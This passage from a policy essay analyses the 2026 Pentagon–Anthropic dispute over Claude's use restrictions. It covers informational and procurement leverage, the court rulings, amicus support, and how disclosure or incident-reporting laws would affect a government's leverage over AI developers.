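The court record shows very little sign that the Pentagon used informational leverage, meaning threats that would have been weaker had the public known everything the Pentagon knew. Anthropic's position was public well before the deadline, because Amodei had published an essay in January on the dangers of AI in weapons and surveillance, and newspapers had described the negotiations. Hegseth threatened to exclude the company or to compel it. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that any official threatened to reveal information about Anthropic or offered to withhold it.

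The two sides disagreed little about the facts. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. The Pentagon's demand was about who should decide, so more published evidence that Claude is unreliable in autonomous weapons would probably not have changed it.

The Pentagon had some private information, including the emails and the executive's remark about the overseas operation. Michael's memo cited the remark as a reason for distrust. The remark would have been just as good a reason if it had been public, so it was not informational leverage either.

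In the earlier formula, then, the information term was close to zero, while P amounted to billions of dollars and the Defense Production Act added to C. Anthropic still refused to give up the two restrictions, either because it valued them at more than it expected to lose or because it expected the courts to block much of the loss. The first explanation fits its statement to the Pentagon that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and the second fits how quickly it sued.

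A disclosure law would barely have reduced the Pentagon's leverage in this dispute, which is strong evidence against the claim that publication neutralises a government's leverage. The case is little evidence either way on the narrower claim that publication removes informational leverage, because the Pentagon had hardly any to lose.

The government's secrecy about its own reasons did hurt Anthropic. The company saw Michael's memo only after it had sued. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models if the Pentagon had asked first. A law requiring developers to publish information would not have helped with this, but one requiring the Pentagon to explain an exclusion before imposing it might have. Even then, officials who had already made up their minds could have found another reason, as the government later did in court.

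#### When one official has both kinds of leverage

The Pentagon could gain more leverage over Anthropic through confidential incident reports. Michael, who negotiated the contract and wrote the memo, is also building the federal system for reporting AI incidents. Developers may soon report their worst failures confidentially to a system designed by an official who also negotiates their contracts.

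The Pentagon could use a developer's incident report as evidence for a designation. Public reports would not reduce its buying power, but, as with selective lawsuits, they would let outsiders check whether a favoured supplier had reported a similar incident.

It is also hard to tell which concessions a company makes because of its contracts. Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI safety four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit. Five companies not in its position also signed, so the timing is weak evidence of pressure. But a company that hopes to win back its largest potential customer has a reason to cooperate with voluntary schemes, even if no one asks it to.

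### What the open record did for Anthropic

Unlike a developer under pressure over a secret report, Anthropic could complain immediately, because the whole dispute was public. Fifteen groups of supporters filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and only one supporter filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, but neither company filed one. The Industry Trade Associations (2026), four technology groups including CCIA, also supported Anthropic.

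In California, the government's own words did it a great deal of damage. Lin relied on several statements and actions:

- Hegseth's post of February 27 accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", which suggested that its opinions were part of the offence.
- Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act days earlier, which implied that Claude was essential to national security.
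- Michael described Anthropic as hostile in the memo of March 2 and wrote on March 4 that a deal was close.
- Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it.

This is good evidence that openness can restrain a government, but the openness came mostly from the government. Officials chose to post their reasons on social media, and the memo and emails came out through the lawsuit. A disclosure law for AI developers would cover none of these documents. Officials who read Lin's ruling might also decide it is safer to say less. Evidence would be much harder to find if the Pentagon enforced Hegseth's ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it, as Lin observed it could.

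Anthropic's openness also hurt it. In his memo, Michael treated the company's public statements as grounds for distrust. When the D.C. Circuit explained how Anthropic restricts what Claude will do, it quoted Amodei and another Anthropic founder on how training gives Claude principles and a character of its own. A legal duty to publish might give a developer some protection against distrust like Michael's, because it is awkward to call a company hostile for obeying the law. But it would also give the government more of the company's own statements to use against it.

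Nor did the weight of outside support decide the case in Washington, where the side with fifteen briefs lost.

### The case for letting the buyer choose

The government's best argument, and a serious one, is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them on lawful uses. An army that has built its planning around Claude can't easily replace it during a war, and the D.C. Circuit's majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that restricted models could shut down and cause operations to fail. Setty (2026), in *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*, reports that the Pentagon told that court in May that Hegseth had acted well within his legal discretion.

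Joel Thayer, who wrote the only brief supporting the government, makes a similar case in his response to Lin's ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic and Lin both accept much of this. In his public refusal, Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and neither the March injunction nor the August ruling requires it to buy from Anthropic. The disagreement is over what the Pentagon may do besides choosing another supplier. Ending the contract would have dealt with the risk that Claude might refuse an order. Hegseth's ban on unrelated dealings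 between private companies would have added very little protection against that risk. An exclusion limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the D.C. Circuit upheld, is easier to defend, because a contractor could otherwise build Claude into a military system without the Pentagon having chosen it.

Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon will therefore keep the first two forms of procurement leverage. It can still require every supplier to accept "any lawful use" and buy from those that agree. On the day Hegseth announced the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. A developer can refuse such terms on principle, but it may then have little influence over how the military uses AI.

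### Developers that sell little to the government

Anthropic is a single, unusual case. It could afford to fight in two courts at once, and several agencies wanted its next model while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of its current one. A smaller developer with an easily replaced product would probably have given in or lost its contracts without attracting much attention.

Even a developer that sells nothing to the government can be exposed to this pressure through its customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 100 a year, including 2 directly from the government, 8 from contractors that use its model in their government work, and 40 from the same contractors' other business. Losing its government contracts would cost it 2. An exclusion like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld would cost it up to 10 if applied across the whole government, and a ban like Hegseth's would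 cost it up to 50. Without direct sales, it could still lose up to 8 from the exclusion or 48 from the ban. Many large American companies are government contractors, so a developer that sells to big business will usually have some exposure.

In this example, the developer's legal exposure is closer to 10 than to 50 as long as Lin's ruling stands and no statute authorizes a wider ban. Nervous contractors could increase the actual loss.

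Procurement leverage is much weaker against a developer that earns its money from consumers, small firms or foreign customers. In the earlier example, full publication lets the developer refuse demands between 70 and 130 when P is 50, and demands between 25 and 85 when P is 5. Officials probably make more small requests than very large ones, so a developer with few ties to the government may benefit from full publication more often.
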